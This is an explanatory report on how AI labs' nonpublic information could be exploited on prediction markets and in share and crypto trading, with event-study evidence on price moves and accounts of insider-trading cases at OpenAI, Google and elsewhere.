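# Keeping AI Labs' Inside Information out of Financial and Prediction Markets

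## What do AI labs know before the public, and where can it be traded?

Inside information, which US lawyers call material nonpublic information (MNPI), is nonpublic information that a reasonable trader would think important. AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, regularly produce it. People at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI know when the next model will come out, how it scored on tests and who will supply the chips, usually some time before anyone outside does.

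Until recently, an employee of OpenAI or Anthropic had few easy ways to turn inside information into money. That changed as prediction markets, where people trade contracts on whether an event will happen, grew and the labs began to sell shares to the public. *Polymarket is in a high-stakes race to win back trust* (Sweet, 2026) reports that combined trading volume on Kalshi and Polymarket rose from $9.75 billion in October 2025 to $26.6 billion by July 2026. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 was the biggest ever, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026).

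Inside information must be both secret and important to traders. A release date stops qualifying once the lab announces it, and a secret that no trader would pay for, such as the seating plan of the research floor, never qualifies. Importance depends on what can be traded. Whether a model comes out on a Tuesday or the following Friday hardly matters to a Google shareholder, but it determines whether a contract on the exact date pays out. Prediction markets have therefore turned a good deal of ordinary office knowledge into inside information.

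News reports often use a looser idea. ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026) describes insider trading on prediction markets as betting by people with a connection to the event. But an OpenAI recruiter who bets on a release with no idea of the date has a connection and is still guessing. What counts is the information. (The law adds finer tests of its own.)

### What a lab knows early

Release dates are the clearest case, because someone at the lab chooses them. In a passage quoted in Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Raise Insider Trading Fears* (2026), CNN noted that nobody knows an election result in advance, but campaign staff may well know whether a candidate will debate by Thursday. A model launch is much more like the debate, and so is a delay or pause. Knowing about either is worth as much to a trader as knowing about a launch, since one can bet against a release date as easily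 as on it.

A lab knows its model's scores on benchmarks (standard tests) before launch, and an unexpectedly high score is bad news for rivals. Deals for chips and computing power matter mostly to the suppliers, because one large order can give a supplier a good year.

Fundraising information is sensitive too. In September 2026, OpenAI planned to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By December it was seeking no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, because investors had shown less interest than it expected, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). The people contacting investors knew about the weak demand before the public did.

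Labs also learn of security flaws in other companies' software, because their models can find them. Until the company fixes a flaw, the lab has secret information about that company's product.

Safety incidents and internal disputes about safety can also matter to traders, as events in September 2026 suggest. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI companies were moving irresponsibly. Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a stock market listing that year, citing safety. He told *Fortune* that "right now would be an ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). Garfinkle wondered whether safety was simply easier to talk about than current business concerns. Whatever the reason, anyone who knew of the decision beforehand had information that investors would have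 paid for.

### How an event contract pays

An event contract pays a fixed sum, usually one dollar, if a stated event happens, and nothing if it does not. Many contracts about AI labs are deadline contracts, which pay if something happens by a given date.

Suppose a share of "released by 13 December" costs 20 cents and pays $1 if the model is out by then. Traders as a group then put the chance of that at roughly 20%. A buyer with $10,000 gets 50,000 shares, which pay $50,000 if the model comes out in time, a profit of $40,000, and nothing if it comes out on the 14th. A buyer who has no special knowledge and agrees with the price earns nothing on average, since a 20% chance of $50,000 is worth $10,000. A trader who pays a price *p* for a share and believes the true probability is *q* expects to make *q* − *p* on it. Someone who knows the model will be out by the 13th has a *q* close to 1,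 and so expects to make about 80 cents on every 20-cent share.

An employee who knew of a delay would make less in this example. The opposite share, which pays a dollar if there is no release by the 13th, would cost about 80 cents, so $10,000 would become $12,500. A company's stock would have to rise 25% to match that return, and no employee could be sure beforehand that it would.

The wording of a contract can make inside knowledge even more valuable. Struct's *Will OpenAI release a new frontier model by December 31* reproduces the terms of a real 2025 contract. OpenAI had to make the model available to the general public by the deadline. An open beta or open waiting list counted, but a closed beta did not. An outsider might have guessed the launch week correctly and still lost because the launch was a closed beta, while people working on the launch would have known which kind it was. In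 total, 468 traders traded $774,000 on that contract.

On a companion contract with a 9 December deadline, 1,184 traders exchanged $737,000, according to Struct's *Will OpenAI release a new frontier model by December 9*. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. In the week before the release, a handful of Polymarket accounts had bet that it would happen by 13 December, and four of them made more than $13,000 in total, according to Drew's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*. Good timing is weak evidence of inside knowledge, because some people guess right and the trades alone do not show who owned the accounts or what the owners knew.

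### Large markets, small markets and hidden names

The $40,000 profit above assumes that somebody will sell 50,000 shares at 20 cents, which nobody will do in a small market. If sellers instead offer 5,000 shares at 20 cents, 5,000 at 40, 5,000 at 70 and 5,000 at 90, the insider spends the first $1,000 at 20 cents, the next $2,000 at 40 and the next $3,500 at 70. The remaining $3,500 buys shares at 90 cents, which can earn only 10 cents each. The whole $10,000 buys about 18,900 shares and makes a profit of about $8,900, less than a quarter of the profit in a deep market. Some markets are far smaller. Struct's *Will OpenAI release a new frontier model on December 8* records a contract in which 29 traders exchanged only $422 in all, so even certain knowledge of the answer was worth very little there.

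Large contracts on AI labs are therefore the first concern, at least for personal profit. The contracts on OpenAI's December release were large by Polymarket's standards. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026), an archive of every trade on Polymarket's first exchange from November 2022 to April 2026, covers $61 billion of trading in 1.3 million markets, or about $47,000 a market. Small markets also deserve attention, because markets with a wide gap between buying and selling prices, typically niche ones, forecast better than others. *Polymarket-v1 Database* suggests that such markets attract informed specialists and put off casual bettors. Those specialists could include insiders, but need not.

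Polymarket and Kalshi also differ in who can see trades and traders' names. Polymarket's international exchange runs on a blockchain, a public ledger. Customers pay in cryptocurrency and trade from wallets, which appear on the ledger as strings of characters. Anyone can see what a wallet bought and when, but the ledger doesn't show the owner's name. *ForesightFlow* (2026), a paper on detecting leaks in such markets, argues that easy worldwide access and pseudonymous trading make them unusually permissive places to use inside information.

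Kalshi handles about two-thirds of the two platforms' combined volume. It runs a US exchange with identified accounts, so it can match a suspicious trade to a person, and sometimes to that person's employer. In February 2026 it fined an employee of the YouTube creator MrBeast $20,000 for insider trading (Roberts, 2026, *Kalshi cofounder levels off-color remark at MrBeast employee caught for insider trading*).

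The contrast between the two companies has become less clear since the end of 2025, when Polymarket opened a separate US exchange. According to Sweet, this exchange is funded in dollars, offers fewer contracts, and is supervised by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator. The law bars Americans from the international exchange, but they have regularly found ways to use it.

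### Shares, stakes and crypto-assets

If a lab is publicly traded, its own shares are the obvious place to trade on its secrets. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 under the symbol ANT. Anthropic (2026) reported a price of $83 a share and proceeds of about $93.5 billion, of which roughly $1.9 billion went to existing shareholders who sold. Google has been listed for many years. According to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list*, SpaceX, which owns the lab xAI, listed in June 2026, days after Anthropic filed for its own listing.

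OpenAI was still a private company at the start of December 2026. On 8 June, it announced that it had filed confidentially for an initial public offering with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of shares and other securities, as ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) reported. It now expects to list in the first half of 2027.

Even when a lab is private, insiders can trade shares in listed companies that own part of it, since those shares respond to the lab's news. When reports came out in June that OpenAI might delay its listing, shares in banks and in SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, fell (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*). Amazon owns nearly 15% of Anthropic, and Google owns about 14%. These stakes are less useful to an insider because Amazon and Google are huge and have many other businesses, so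 a lab's good news may barely move their share prices.

Inside information about a lab can also affect the share prices of its suppliers, customers and rivals. Lawyers call it shadow trading when someone uses inside information about one company to trade the securities of another that the information affects, as when a lab employee hears of a big chip order and buys the chip maker's shares. Anthropic's suppliers, rivals and owners now overlap. Alongside its public sale, it sold about $26 billion of shares at the same $83 price to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. Most of these companies make or design chips, and Google and Microsoft also sell AI products.

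Before an AI lab goes public, people trade claims on its private shares. Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* reports that Anthropic, while still private, warned that any transfer its board had not approved was void, and named eight trading platforms. Buyers often go through special-purpose vehicles, which are companies that exist only to hold a stake. Some of these vehicles own no shares, only an agreement with somebody who does. Axios judged such agreements almost impossible for a lab to police.

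Perpetual futures don't require shares either. They are derivatives with no expiry date, whose holders gain or lose as a reference price moves. Before Anthropic's first trade, they pointed to a rise of 25% on the $83 price, to about $104, according to *Dario and Daniela Amodei ring the Nasdaq bell as Anthropic starts trading* (Dina, 2026). Someone with inside information about Anthropic could therefore have traded on it before the company's shares were public.

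Crypto-assets matter here mainly because a lab may learn of security flaws in them before the public does. A coin keeps its value only while the mathematics and software that protect it are secure. A person who learned that a lab's model had found a weakness in either could use derivatives, which trade around the clock, to bet that the price would fall.

### Who learns early

A lab's staff are the first to know, and they include many people besides researchers, such as those who write the launch announcement, set the prices and brief the sales team. At Anthropic, many of these people also own shares and could sell a tenth of their holdings on the first day of trading. OpenAI has already dismissed an employee who used its confidential information on prediction markets, according to a *Wired* report excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*.

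Contractors do much of the same work from outside the company. Outside evaluators test models for dangerous abilities before release, so they may know that a launch is near and that something has gone wrong with it. Cloud partners have to prepare computing capacity, and the date it must be ready is a fair hint of the launch date.

Deals and share listings also give inside information to people outside the labs. Anthropic's announcement names 22 banks that worked on its share sale, not counting lawyers and accountants. In June, OpenAI made its confidential filing public because it expected the news to leak, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever* (2026). Auditors see clients' figures before investors do, and an employee of the accounting firm KPMG reportedly faces charges over Polymarket bets on audit clients, according to Tupikova's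 September article, *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients* (2026).

Government officials learn nonpublic information when labs brief them on new models or report incidents. In April 2026, the first US federal indictment for insider trading on a prediction market named a public servant. Prosecutors charged an Army master sergeant with using classified information about a military operation in Venezuela to make about $410,000 on Polymarket (*Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill*, 2026).

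Reporters get launch details under embargo, a promise not to publish before a set time. Anyone who lives with these people may learn the details too. A partner who overhears an engineer's call at home may know as much about the release date as the engineer does, but hasn't signed a confidentiality agreement.

### Three kinds of harm

The simplest harm occurs when an employee trades on inside information and whoever sold the 20-cent shares loses money. The lab is harmed too, because the employee now has a private interest in its decisions. An engineer who holds 50,000 shares of "released by 13 December" has a strong reason to argue on the 12th that the model is ready, whatever the last safety test found.

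A person can also tip, that is, pass inside information to someone who trades on it. The tipper may never open a trading account, so a lab that checks only its own employees' trades would miss the tip. A tip can pass through several people, and the one who trades on it may have no visible link to the lab.

The remaining harm is that outsiders can infer the secret from the price, even if nobody can identify who traded on it. Landymore (2026) makes this complaint about bets on war in *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets*. In April, 50 new Polymarket accounts placed substantial bets on a ceasefire between the US and Iran in the hours before President Trump announced one, according to the Associated Press. Whether or not the owners had inside information, anyone watching the market could have inferred that a ceasefire might be coming. A lab's rivals can likewise watch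 a contract on its next release and hurry their own launch. An unfixed security flaw is more dangerous, since attackers can infer where to look from a sudden fall in the price of one coin.

A small market limits an insider's profit, but trading in it can reveal more of what the insider knows. In the small market imagined earlier, the insider made only $8,900 but pushed the price from 20 cents to 90. In a deep market, the same $10,000 might hardly have moved the price. Dismissing the trader afterwards does not make the date secret again.

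## How much do prices move on news from AI labs?

Unlike an event contract, a share or a coin has no fixed payout, so the profit from trading on a secret depends on how far the price moves when the news comes out. Most model releases have moved share prices very little. A few pieces of lab news came just before falls of 5% to 35%, mostly in the shares of companies other than the lab.

### How to measure a move

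Share prices change every day for reasons unrelated to AI. Economists use a method called an event study to estimate how much of a change came from one piece of news.

They begin by estimating how the share usually moves with the market, using an earlier period that the news is unlikely to have affected. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026), which includes a small event study of Anthropic's announcements, used roughly the period from 120 to 20 trading days before each one. This gives two numbers: *β*, how far the share tends to move when the market moves 1%, and *α*, how far it drifts on a day when the market is flat. Together they give the return to expect on the day of the news. Subtracting that from the actual return leaves the abnormal return, which the market does not explain:

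abnormal return = actual return − (*α* + *β* × market return)

For example, Nvidia's shares fell 17.0% on 27 January 2025, a week after the Chinese lab DeepSeek released its R1 model. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell 1.5%, according to Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*. Suppose that *α* is zero and *β* is 2. The expected return was then −3%, and the abnormal return was −14%. If Nvidia's abnormal returns usually vary by about 3 percentage points a day, a fall of 14 points is far too large to be ordinary noise. (The true figure may be worse than −14%. Nvidia is such a large part of the S&P 500 that its own fall pulled the index down, so subtracting the index removes some of the effect.)

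Subtracting the market's movement doesn't remove the effect of other news about the company. On 3 February 2026, shares in the French advertising group Publicis fell more than 9%. Investors were worried about a new Anthropic product, but Publicis had also just reported its results, and no calculation can show how much of that one day's fall each caused. Averaging over many events helps, because unrelated good and bad news tends to cancel out.

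The measured price move also depends on which days are counted. In late February 2026, Anthropic's claims that its AI could modernise old business software alarmed investors. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* found that companies paid to maintain such software fell 6.4%, relative to large software companies, over the three trading days centred on 24 February. If the count starts on the 24th, the fall is only 0.9%, because most of it came on the 23rd, the day before the date the study treats as the event.

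### Most model releases move shares very little

Famous crashes are a biased sample, since reporters look for a cause after prices fall. Researchers who start from a list of releases find much smaller effects.

Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, studied 29 releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. They compared the US companies whose shares had followed growth in AI use most closely with those whose shares had followed it least. From the release day to five trading days later, the first group outperformed the second by 1.7%, or by 0.9% after adjusting for other known influences on returns. Over only the release day and the next trading day, the adjusted gap was about 0.5%, too small to distinguish from chance. For 36 releases by other labs, the adjusted gap was close to zero even over the longer period.

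Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, looked at 47 releases and found mostly insignificant effects on large US technology companies. A prediction market was more sensitive. The price of Polymarket's contract on GPT-5's release week began to rise on 3 August 2025, four days before the model came out.

Some major releases had no visible effect on the share prices of companies that might have seemed vulnerable. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026. Over the three trading days around that date, the software-maintenance companies studied in *AI Agents in Financial Markets* moved by an average of 0.04% relative to large software companies. Banks, insurers and payment companies fell about 3%. The paper links that fall to a report on AI and jobs from Anthropic, but the connection is doubtful because the report came out on the same day as GPT-5.4.

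Government bonds have shown a clearer response. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined 30 releases and found that yields on US government bonds fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities. A fall of that size raises the price of a ten-year bond by about 1%. The decline began before the releases, perhaps because some outside experts had early access to the models. The pattern would be hard to trade on, though. The decline built up over weeks, and Björkegren found that yields rose around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download, so the average effect across all 47 releases was about zero.

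### DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

Prices fell much further after the release of two Chinese models, DeepSeek R1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 (released on 16 July 2026). Taboga compared the market's reactions to the two releases, without adjusting for moves in the overall market.

| Asset | DeepSeek R1 (24–27 January 2025) | Kimi K3 (15–17 July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| US semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
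| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax (Chinese AI lab) | no figure | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI (Chinese AI lab) | no figure | −35.1% |

The S&P 500 fell by the same amount both times, but different companies suffered. DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million tokens (word fragments) of input for R1, when OpenAI charged $15 for its comparable model. Investors reasoned that if good AI needed so little computing power, the world would need fewer of Nvidia's chips. Kimi K3 cost about as much as other leading models. Taboga thinks it was bad news mainly for labs that sold something similar and had no other large business. Alibaba also makes AI models but earns money in many other ways, and its shares barely moved.

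Other news makes both readings less certain. Companies were reporting results in each period, and in July 2026 chip shares were already losing value while the war between the US and Iran was escalating again. Taboga warns that the models' effect could even have been larger than the falls, since other news could have pushed prices up as well as down.

An insider profits by predicting how other traders will react, whether or not those traders are right. An insider at DeepSeek who knew only R1's release date might have traded too early, because R1 had been public for a week before Nvidia's shares crashed. By 27 January, DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US App Store, and Nvidia lost roughly $590 billion in value that day, according to *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026). Investors who sold because they expected weaker demand for chips were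 wrong, at least over the following year, because Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion between April 2025 and April 2026.

### Anthropic's plug-ins and software companies

On Friday 30 January 2026, Anthropic announced 11 plug-ins for Cowork, its AI agent for office work, including one that reviews contracts (Goodman, *How legal tech and Anthropic are responding to the SaaSpocalypse*). The following Tuesday, Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, fell nearly 18%. RELX, another legal publisher, fell 14%, and the online legal service LegalZoom fell 19.7%, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026). The S&P 500 fell only 0.84%, so adjusting for the overall market barely changes these figures.

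*Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow Business* (Marchese, 2026) notes that a Canadian bank had cut its target price for Thomson Reuters from C$300 to C$190 earlier in the week that Anthropic announced its plug-ins. The shares had already lost almost half their value in a year. Anthropic's announcement probably set off the slide that followed, but investors were already inclined to sell.

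*Investors Panic Over Agentic AI* reports that software shares recovered somewhat later in the month, after Anthropic formed partnerships with some of the companies whose shares had fallen. Anthropic staff who worked on those partnerships therefore knew in advance about news that could raise software share prices.

### The Claude Mythos draft and cybersecurity companies

In February 2026, cybersecurity shares fell after Anthropic introduced a tool for finding security flaws, but the evidence that the tool caused the fall is weak. Trackinsight (2026) reports that European cybersecurity funds lost 3.58% in a week and were down 7.95% for the year, so more than half of the year's loss came before that week.

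The leak of a draft announcement the following month is stronger evidence. Anthropic had left nearly 3,000 unpublished files, including draft blog posts, in a store that anyone could search. On 26 March, *Fortune* reported that one draft described Claude Mythos, a model more capable than any Anthropic then sold, with dangerous hacking abilities. The next morning, shares in the security company Tenable fell more than 13% before recovering to a loss of about 8%, according to LongPort's *AI "Backfiring" on Cybersecurity?*. CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler each ended the day down roughly 6%, and a cybersecurity fund lost 4.5%, according to CNBC figures relayed by Claw Times. The S&P 500 lost about 1%, a rounded figure from ThreatCluster's *Cybersecurity Stocks Plummet Amid Anthropic's AI Model Leak* (2026), so the three larger companies fell roughly 5 percentage points more than the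 market.

This episode comes close to showing what inside information at a lab can be worth, because the news that moved prices was itself inside information. Anthropic had announced nothing and had no product on sale. Anyone at the company who had read the draft before 26 March already had the information that made investors sell on the 27th.

But knowing the draft's contents did not make it obvious which way cybersecurity shares would move. The investment bank Stephens argued that models like Mythos could increase the threat from hackers and would not necessarily reduce the need for security companies, according to Stocktwits' *CRWD, PANW, OKTA, ZS Stocks Tumble*. On that view, the shares should have risen. CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration* reports that they fell again in April, when Anthropic officially disclosed what the model could do, even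 though the company was working with the industry.

### Bitcoin and the cryptography findings

Bitcoin had the sharpest fall of any large asset. On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency urged organisations to move faster to newer forms of encryption, mentioning AI models that solve hard mathematical problems. Bitcoin still traded near $59,500 on the morning of Thursday 3 December. *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 on AI cryptography fears* reports that the price had touched $40,810 by Saturday, a fall of 31% in about two days.

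Later that Saturday, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but said there was no immediate threat to the public. The price recovered to $44,600. The statement's content and timing were also inside information, since someone who knew them in advance could have bought near the bottom and made about 8%.

The findings explain only part of the fall. False rumours circulated that OpenAI had matched the code-breaking power of a quantum computer. Many traders had bought with borrowed money, and exchanges closed $3.66 billion of their positions in 24 hours, according to the Chinese news report *AI加密安全担忧冲击币圈* (凤凰网科技, 2026). Forced sales like these push a price down further, whatever the original news was. Bitcoin had also been falling for months, and by 7 December it was down over 40% since early September, according to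 *Bitcoin Has Collapsed Spectacularly as Fear Spreads of AI Cracking Its Cryptography* (Tangermann, 2026).

Bitcoin fell about 25% over the week and an index of 20 crypto-assets fell about 22%, because the same fear affected them all. An event study that used other coins as its market benchmark would therefore find almost no effect. The benchmark has to be something the news doesn't affect.

### What a 30% chance of a delay is worth

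Lab staff often know something is likely before anyone knows it is certain. The usual test of whether an uncertain event is important enough to count as inside information is to weigh its probability together with its size. The US Supreme Court approved this test in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988).

Suppose a lab has a 30% chance of delaying its next model, and its shares would fall 10% if it did. The expected fall is 0.30 × 10% = 3%. Few investors would ignore that, so the information is probably important even though the delay will probably not happen.

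A trader's advantage also depends on what the market already believes. If outsiders put the chance of a delay at 10%, the stock price already includes an expected fall of 1%, and trading on the secret would gain only about 2% on average. The same knowledge is worth far more on a deadline contract. A bet on the delay would cost about 10 cents a share and be worth 30 cents on average, an expected profit of 200%, although the buyer would still lose the whole stake seven times out of ten.

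The 10% fall is an assumption, and it is probably too high for a routine release. If a delay would move the shares by only 1%, a 30% chance of a delay implies an expected move of 0.3%, which is less than the shares move on an ordinary day.

### Which information needs the strictest handling

Unpublished weaknesses in cryptography or crypto-assets should come first because prices could fall sharply, an insider can easily guess which way they will move, and the markets never close.

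Unannounced products and abilities that threaten an industry should come next, including draft announcements of them. Shares in companies that had no part in making Mythos or the Cowork plug-ins fell steeply after the Mythos draft and the plug-ins came out. A lab that checks only trading in its own shares would miss trades in those companies, although the law on such trades is partly unsettled. Large changes in the cost of building or running AI belong in the same group because they affect chip makers.

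Ordinary release dates need a great deal of protection from people who bet on event contracts but less from share traders, so a lab can't safely give any secret a single rating for both markets.

There is little evidence yet on how a lab's own shares react to news, because Anthropic listed so recently. When Anthropic was still private, futures tied to its value fell just 1.8% around the release of Kimi K3, while Zhipu AI lost more than a third of its value.

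## What have insiders at AI and technology companies been caught doing?

OpenAI fired an employee over bets on prediction markets, *Wired* reported in February 2026. This remains the clearest confirmed case of someone betting on an AI lab's own secrets. The other cases come from Google's search business, a YouTube studio, a brokerage and an accounting firm, and none concerns an AI model. They are still a fair guide to what could happen at a lab, because the secrets were similar, such as results awaiting an announcement, and most of the bets were on exchanges where people also bet on AI releases.

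### The OpenAI dismissal

OpenAI's head of applications, Fidji Simo, announced the dismissal to staff in an internal message, writing that the employee had "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets (e.g. Polymarket)", according to the *Wired* report excerpted in Slashdot. OpenAI has not named the person or described the trades, so the public doesn't know what the employee knew, whether it came from their own work or from a colleague, or how much they made. Neither the *Wired* excerpt nor Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* mentions a criminal charge.

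OpenAI has also not said what prompted its investigation, which is the detail other labs could learn most from. If OpenAI spotted the bets itself, its checks are worth copying. If a colleague or an exchange reported the employee, a lab might get more from a good reporting channel than from searching trading records.

A written rule failed to prevent the trading. Spokesperson Kayla Wood said that OpenAI's policies forbid staff to use confidential information for personal gain, including in prediction markets. Wood said this after the dismissal, so the policy may not have named prediction markets when the employee was trading. In December 2025, The Information reported that more companies were making sure their existing bans on trading stocks with confidential information also covered prediction markets.

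### Suspicious bets on OpenAI's launches

Trading records suggest that other people may have used OpenAI's confidential information to place bets. For example, four accounts made a total of more than $13,000 betting on when GPT-5.2 would be released, though that averages only a little over $3,000 per account.

Unusual Whales, a financial data company, flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets as suspected insider trades on OpenAI events since March 2023, according to the *Wired* report. It looked at each account's age, its trading history and the size of the bet, among other things. The trades included bets on the releases of GPT-5, the video generator Sora and the ChatGPT browser, and on whether Sam Altman would keep his job.

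The bets on the browser look the most suspicious. In the 40 hours before the launch, 13 wallets with no trading history bet a combined $309,486 on the right outcome, an average of nearly $24,000 each. Few people would make a first bet that large on the launch of a web browser. But one person may have opened all 13 wallets, and a public clue could have alerted attentive outsiders. These figures also leave out any new wallets that bet on the wrong outcome. If there were many of those, 13 correct ones would be much less surprising.

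An older example is weaker evidence of insider trading. In November 2023, two days after OpenAI's board removed Altman, someone used a new wallet to bet that he would return. They made over $16,000 and never used the wallet to bet again. But journalists were already reporting talks about bringing Altman back, so anyone who believed those reports could have placed the same bet.

None of these flags proves who traded. OpenAI has not said whether any of the 60 wallets belonged to the employee it dismissed.

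### Google's "Year in Search"

In the Google case, prosecutors say they have a named person and the dates on which he looked at the secret, both of which are missing for those wallets. On 27 May 2026 they announced charges against Michele Spagnuolo, an Italian software engineer at Google who lived in Switzerland. The account below is the government's and remains an allegation.

Each December, Google publishes Year in Search, a list of the year's top trending searches. In October 2025, Polymarket began taking bets on the results. Spagnuolo's job gave him access to an internal tool that showed the data in advance. According to *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, the tool carried a banner with "Google Confidential" in red. Spagnuolo had also certified that he understood various Google confidentiality and ethics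 policies.

He allegedly opened the data around 15 October and started betting the next day through an account called AlphaRaccoon. He first bet that the rapper Kendrick Lamar would be the most-searched person of the year. On 27 November he looked again and saw that the singer d4vd had overtaken Lamar, according to Morrison Foerster's *DOJ and CFTC Bring Parallel Insider Trading Actions*. About three hours later he bet on d4vd, whom Polymarket's traders gave almost no chance. Google announced on 4 December that d4vd had come first.

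Prosecutors say Spagnuolo risked a total of $2,754,092 and made about $1.2 million. Press reports give different numbers of bets because the official sources differ. The criminal complaint refers to about 25 outcomes, while the CFTC's announcement of its own civil case, reproduced by Mondo Visione, refers to at least 23 contracts.

Most of the money did not go on long shots like d4vd. Lee (2026), in *Google Engineer Peeked at Year in Search Then Monetized Inside Info*, quotes the complaint's figures for four large bets, all on "No". A winning share pays a dollar, so the prices show roughly what each bet would have made.

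| Event that AlphaRaccoon bet against | Stake | Average price of a "No" share | Profit if correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bianca Censori is the most-searched person | $937,688 | 85 cents | about $165,000 |
| Pope Leo XIV is the most-searched person | $613,587 | 56 cents | about $482,000 |
| Donald Trump is the most-searched person | $509,149 | 90 cents | about $57,000 |
| Donald Trump is in the top five | $171,612 | 66 cents | about $88,000 |

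Together these four bets would have made about $793,000, roughly two-thirds of the alleged profit. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A Google engineer is facing federal charges*, misread the complaint's 85% as the chance that Censori, who is married to Kanye West, would come first. If that were right, a "No" share would have cost about 15 cents, and the Censori bet alone would have made more than $5 million.

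Much of AlphaRaccoon's alleged gain came from knowing that a likely outcome was certain, so an insider can profit even when the secret isn't surprising. Such bets take a lot of capital. The Censori bet tied up nearly a million dollars to earn $165,000.

Other traders noticed the account first, and speculated on Discord and X that AlphaRaccoon's owner worked at a technology company. Morrison Foerster reports that, according to the CFTC, their suspicions informed the government's investigation. Polymarket says it also cooperated. Prosecutors allege that Spagnuolo deleted the username after the speculation began. They also allege that he swapped his winnings between cryptocurrencies and used a service that obscures wallet addresses. The account's trades remain on the public ledger.

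The FBI's case became public nearly six months after the last bet. Police arrested Spagnuolo in New York, and a judge released him on a $2.25 million bond, according to ABC News' *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information to make $1M* (2026). He faces charges of commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. The CFTC also wants him to give up the profits, pay penalties and accept a permanent trading ban.

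In September, the Google engineer's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges, arguing in part that his bets were gambling outside the reach of US law (Slashdot, *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling*, 2026). In October, a judge was also considering another Manhattan case, against the soldier accused of betting on the Venezuela operation (Fisher, *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet*, 2026).

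Google's weak point was access control. An FBI official said that Spagnuolo had abused his "elevated access", but Google said the tool was available to all employees. If Google is right, its whole workforce could look up results that only the people preparing the campaign needed. The red banner and the signed policies didn't stop Spagnuolo from opening the data, though they may help prosecutors show that he knew it was secret.

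Google seems to have had useful records. The complaint draws heavily on the company's documents and staff, according to Sidley's *Prediction Market “Insider Trading” Revisited* (2026), and prosecutors almost certainly needed some kind of log to date his visits to the tool. Such a log can connect a person to a suspicious trade once somebody thinks to check it, and in this case outsiders seem to have supplied the reason to check.

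### MrBeast's video editor

The sums were far smaller in the case of Artem Kaptur, who edited videos for MrBeast. An editor sees a video before the public does. Kalshi had contracts on MrBeast's videos, and Kaptur bet about $4,000 on them in August and September 2025. Roberts puts his profit at over $5,000. (Some headlines gave the $4,000 as the profit.)

Kalshi noticed that Kaptur had "near-perfect trading success on markets with low odds", according to Tubefilter's *Kalshi has accused a MrBeast editor of insider trading* (2026). Kalshi found out where he worked and concluded, in a disciplinary finding rather than a court verdict, that he probably had access to inside information.

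Kalshi froze the account before Kaptur could withdraw any profit and reported the case to the CFTC, according to WBHM's *Kalshi reveals insider trading case against editor for MrBeast*. Kalshi also banned him for two years. TheWrap's *MrBeast Editor Banned From Kalshi for Insider Trading* gives the fine as $20,397.58, which might consist of $5,397.58 in profit plus a $15,000 penalty.

His employer, Beast Industries, dismissed him in early March 2026, about a week after Kalshi published the case and about five months after the last trades. The company said it had a longstanding policy against using its confidential information. Its chief executive, Jeff Housenbold, said he had also banned employees and contestants from trading several months earlier, according to Pollard (2026), in *MrBeast fired video editor after the predictions market Kalshi accused the employee*. That ban could have come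 before or after Kaptur's bets.

Either way, Beast Industries had no obvious way to check whether its roughly 500 people obeyed. Kalshi could see the trades and knew the traders' names, while Beast Industries knew who had worked on which video. A Beast Industries spokesperson asked exchanges to share their findings more openly. Housenbold also pointed out that outsiders can know secrets too, such as a camera operator hired for the day, whom a staff policy may not cover.

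### Robinhood's engineers

In September 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged two engineers at Robinhood, the online brokerage, with using confidential information from their jobs to trade crypto futures. Each allegedly made over $50,000, according to Law360's *Robinhood Engineers Hit With Crypto-Futures Insider Charges*. They traded on Hyperliquid, a decentralised exchange, where software on a blockchain runs the market instead of a broker.

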